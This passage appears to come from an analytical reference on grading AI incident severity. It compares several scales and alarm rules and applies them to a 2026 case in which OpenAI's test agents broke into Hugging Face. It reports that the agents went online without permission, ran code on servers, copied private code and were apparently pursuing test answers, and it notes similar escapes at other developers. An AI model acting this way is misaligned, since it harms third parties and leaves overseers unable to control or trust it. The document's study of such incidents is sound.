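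Even with better anchors, the scales would lack a rule for combining scores. An incident that scores 3 in five categories has the same highest class as one that scores 3 in a single category. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of AI answers to patients, offers a partial solution. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, with 5 for telling a patient to stop taking insulin and 1 for suggesting a saline rinse. The overall grade is the highest score in any category, but the study also reports the number of categories in which it found a risk. The Grok case might then be recorded as "class 3, in four categories", which keeps the number of categories without adding up class numbers.

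A regulator would still have to decide how many categories are enough to escalate. Suppose three scores of 3 counted as a 4. The Grok images could count as toxic content, invasion of privacy, violation of rights and unequal treatment of women, but these are largely four descriptions of the same wrong. The rule would therefore raise false alarms about incidents that fit under overlapping headings. It would also miss some of the worst incidents, such as a fault that killed 90 people and did no other harm, which would score 3 in only one category and stay at 3.

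### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The Grok and chatbot cases escalated in the test because the fourth criterion allowed assessors to group many small events and grade them as one. Gomez and colleagues judged that the Grok images together reached class 4 or 5. Since the anchors didn't produce a 4 in any category, this judgement must rest partly on something else, and another assessor could reasonably have graded the images 3. Grouping therefore handles small events more convincingly than it makes up for missing anchors.

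The idea comes from finance, where the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to add up computer incidents that have the same root cause. DORA's thresholds include more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states, and losses above €100,000.

Suppose a faulty update interrupts a bank's payment app eight times. Each interruption affects a different 15,000 clients and costs €20,000, which is below the thresholds for both clients and cost. Together the interruptions affect 120,000 clients and cost €160,000, which is above both thresholds. California's SB 53, by contrast, has no rule for adding incidents together.

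Gomez and colleagues divide the causes of AI incidents into technical causes, model capabilities and surrounding circumstances, each with its own time window. The choice of causes and windows largely determines the number of false alarms. For example, suppose a regulator receives 40 reports a month of chatbots giving wrong medical advice, each concerning 250 people. Grouping the reports by month gives 10,000 people per group, but grouping them by year gives 120,000, enough to pass a threshold of 100,000 although nothing has got worse. A short window avoids this false alarm but misses harms that build up slowly.

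The definition of a cause matters just as much. Grouping incidents by "the same software fault" would produce small groups that a company can do something about, while grouping them by "a language model was wrong" would put thousands of unrelated mistakes together and make almost anything look like a crisis.

Grouping also requires someone who can see all the incidents. A bank has records of its own failures, but an AI developer can't see what people do with a rival's model. Sharing data between developers would help, but pooled logs would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found.

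### Watching for abnormal change

Grouping works less well when a harm never stops. Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a "standing condition" because it constantly affects many people in many countries at a low level, with no clear beginning or end. It therefore always meets the criteria about crossing borders. If meeting those criteria is enough to escalate, alerts will be constant and people will ignore them; otherwise, nobody escalates the harm at all.

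Banks have the same problem with fraud, because there is always some. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose doing this for AI. Developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set limits for sudden spikes and sustained increases.

Some alarms would be due to chance. Suppose regulators track 13 kinds of harm at five developers every week, and each figure follows a bell curve around a steady average. If an alarm goes off whenever a figure is two standard deviations above its average, there will be about 77 false alarms a year. At three standard deviations there will be about five, but more real increases will go unnoticed. In a category that averages four incidents a week, with a standard deviation of two, the stricter alarm goes off only if there are more than ten incidents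 in a week.

With figures as large as OpenAI's, chance matters less and user growth matters more. If ChatGPT gained 10% more users and the share with risk factors stayed at 0.07%, about 50,000 more people would have them. An alarm based on the number would go off even though the chatbot was no more dangerous to each user, while one based on the share would not register that more people might need help. Regulators probably need both figures, and they need to know when a developer changes its detection method, since that can also change the figures.

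The available data fall far short of this. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, because the two companies measured different things. Both figures also come from one-off studies. Until there are common definitions, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

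A baseline can also make a bad situation look normal. If 500,000 people in distress is already too many, an alarm that responds only to change won't go off while the figure stays there. The Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. A fixed limit like this could supplement the alarm for abnormal change, though somebody would have to decide where to set it.

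### Near misses and potential severity

The Moltbook researchers got into the database in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to an account. Gomez and colleagues graded the harm done as class 2 or 3, but thought it could have reached class 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. They classed the incident as an alert based on the eighth criterion.

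Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. In the Moltbook case, the unprotected database was a hazard, and putting it online created a situation where harm could happen. The researchers' entry was a near miss. It would have been a harm event if thieves had got in instead and used the tokens. An engineer can learn as much from the near miss as from a theft, because the flaw in the database was the same at every stage.

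Assessors can't observe potential severity, however, so they have to imagine what might have happened, and almost any security flaw could then lead to a catastrophe. If one in 100 exposed databases would lead to class 4 harm unless someone fixed it, escalating all of them by their potential would produce 99 false alarms for each real one. An alert takes far fewer resources than an international response, so it seems a reasonable compromise for cases like Moltbook. The record should still contain both the actual and the potential grade, because an incident graded "2 to 3, potentially 4 to 5" needs different work from one graded 3.

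Near misses are also easy to hide, because often only the developer knows about one and has little reason to tell anybody. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, caution that people may not report voluntarily to an agency that can fine them. Systems that aim both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible are therefore rare. One solution is to run a separate system for each purpose. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

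### Grading the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). None of the scales uses the number of attackers, so an assessor has to start with the consequences.

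Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. Axios later reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the agents were unable to make one.

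The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, where OpenAI (2026) saw no evidence of wider damage. None of these reports mentions deaths or injuries, or gives a figure for Hugging Face's losses. The only costs indicated are OpenAI's own, which the headline of Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put in the millions.

The grades below are this reference's own. They cover the harm done, as far as the published reports establish it.

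| Scheme | Grade | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|
| Five-class scale from the Delphi survey | 2 (Minor), or 3 (Substantial) if direct losses exceeded $1 million | The repairs almost certainly cost more than $10,000 |
| Harm Severity Levels | Below class 1 | No reported deaths, and no evidence of $10 million in damage |
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" threshold | Not reached | No reported casualties, and no evidence of losses near $1 billion |
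| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Escalate | The developer lost control of its agents |

The first three grades differ mainly because the scales start at different levels of harm. If assessors agreed that the direct losses were $5 million, they would still report a moderate harm on the Delphi scale (Substantial), a negligible one on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, where the lowest class starts at $10 million, and one far from catastrophic under California's financial threshold of $1 billion.

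Assessors could also disagree about which losses to count. The Delphi scale counts direct financial loss, which includes the cost of rebuilding servers but probably not OpenAI's bad publicity. OpenAI also delayed its next model while it reviewed its safety practices. If an assessor counted the cost of that delay, the total might exceed $10 million and put the intrusion in class 1 of the Harm Severity Levels.

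SB 53's definition also depends on how the harm came about, and the intrusion comes much closer to meeting that part, because agents that attack another company without a human directing them are doing one of the things the law lists. The intrusion caused too little harm to meet the definition. But the definition covers foreseeable risks as well as past harm, so a developer could not dismiss the danger of a larger attack just because this one stayed below the threshold.

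Gomez and colleagues' criteria give the most serious result because the amount of harm doesn't matter once a developer has lost control. The evidence that OpenAI lost control is strong, since it did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Without the third criterion, the intrusion would probably be an alert, because its severity is below class 4 and most of the damage seems repairable, although nobody can undo the copying of private code.

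The grade would also have changed over time. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent ran on. Nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that a criminal was directing the agent, so an assessor would probably have chosen "alert". On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, and the same assessor could then have chosen "escalate", although the harm to Hugging Face had not changed.

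OpenAI had relevant evidence much earlier. Axios reports that about a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. After the alert, staff traced the activity to the agents but decided that the test could continue. Under a broad definition of lost control, the third criterion would have escalated the case weeks before the intrusion. But the same definition would trigger an international response whenever an agent visited a forbidden website during a test. Gomez and colleagues gave only an alert to the case of the coding agent that attacked a programmer, so they don't escalate every agent that misbehaves. They would need a more exact definition of lost control to decide which cases to escalate.

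The potential severity of the intrusion depends on what we imagine going differently. OpenAI says the agents were after the answers to their test. With that aim, they had little reason to damage anything, and class 3 may be close to the worst they would have done. But someone with the same access and a different aim might have altered software or models that many other companies download. The CrowdStrike failure cost billions of dollars, so a potential grade of 4 (Severe) on the Delphi scale seems credible if the access was sufficient and nobody would have noticed in time.

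Wisakanto and colleagues' method can include this possibility because it is designed for harms that haven't happened yet. Suppose assessors thought there was a 2% chance that another escape of this kind would do at least $7 billion of damage during the assessment period. That damage falls in severity class 3 and that chance in likelihood level 7, which together give a risk grade of 6 out of 9. An intrusion too small for the lowest severity class can therefore be evidence of a fairly serious risk.

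Anthropic found three separate cases of its own models doing the same thing, according to Fortune, and Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests. An assessor could group all of these incidents under the fourth criterion, since they seem to share a cause. Their combined direct losses might still be too small for class 4, which starts at $100 million. But escapes at three developers are much stronger evidence that it will happen again than an escape at one, and a severity class doesn't record that.
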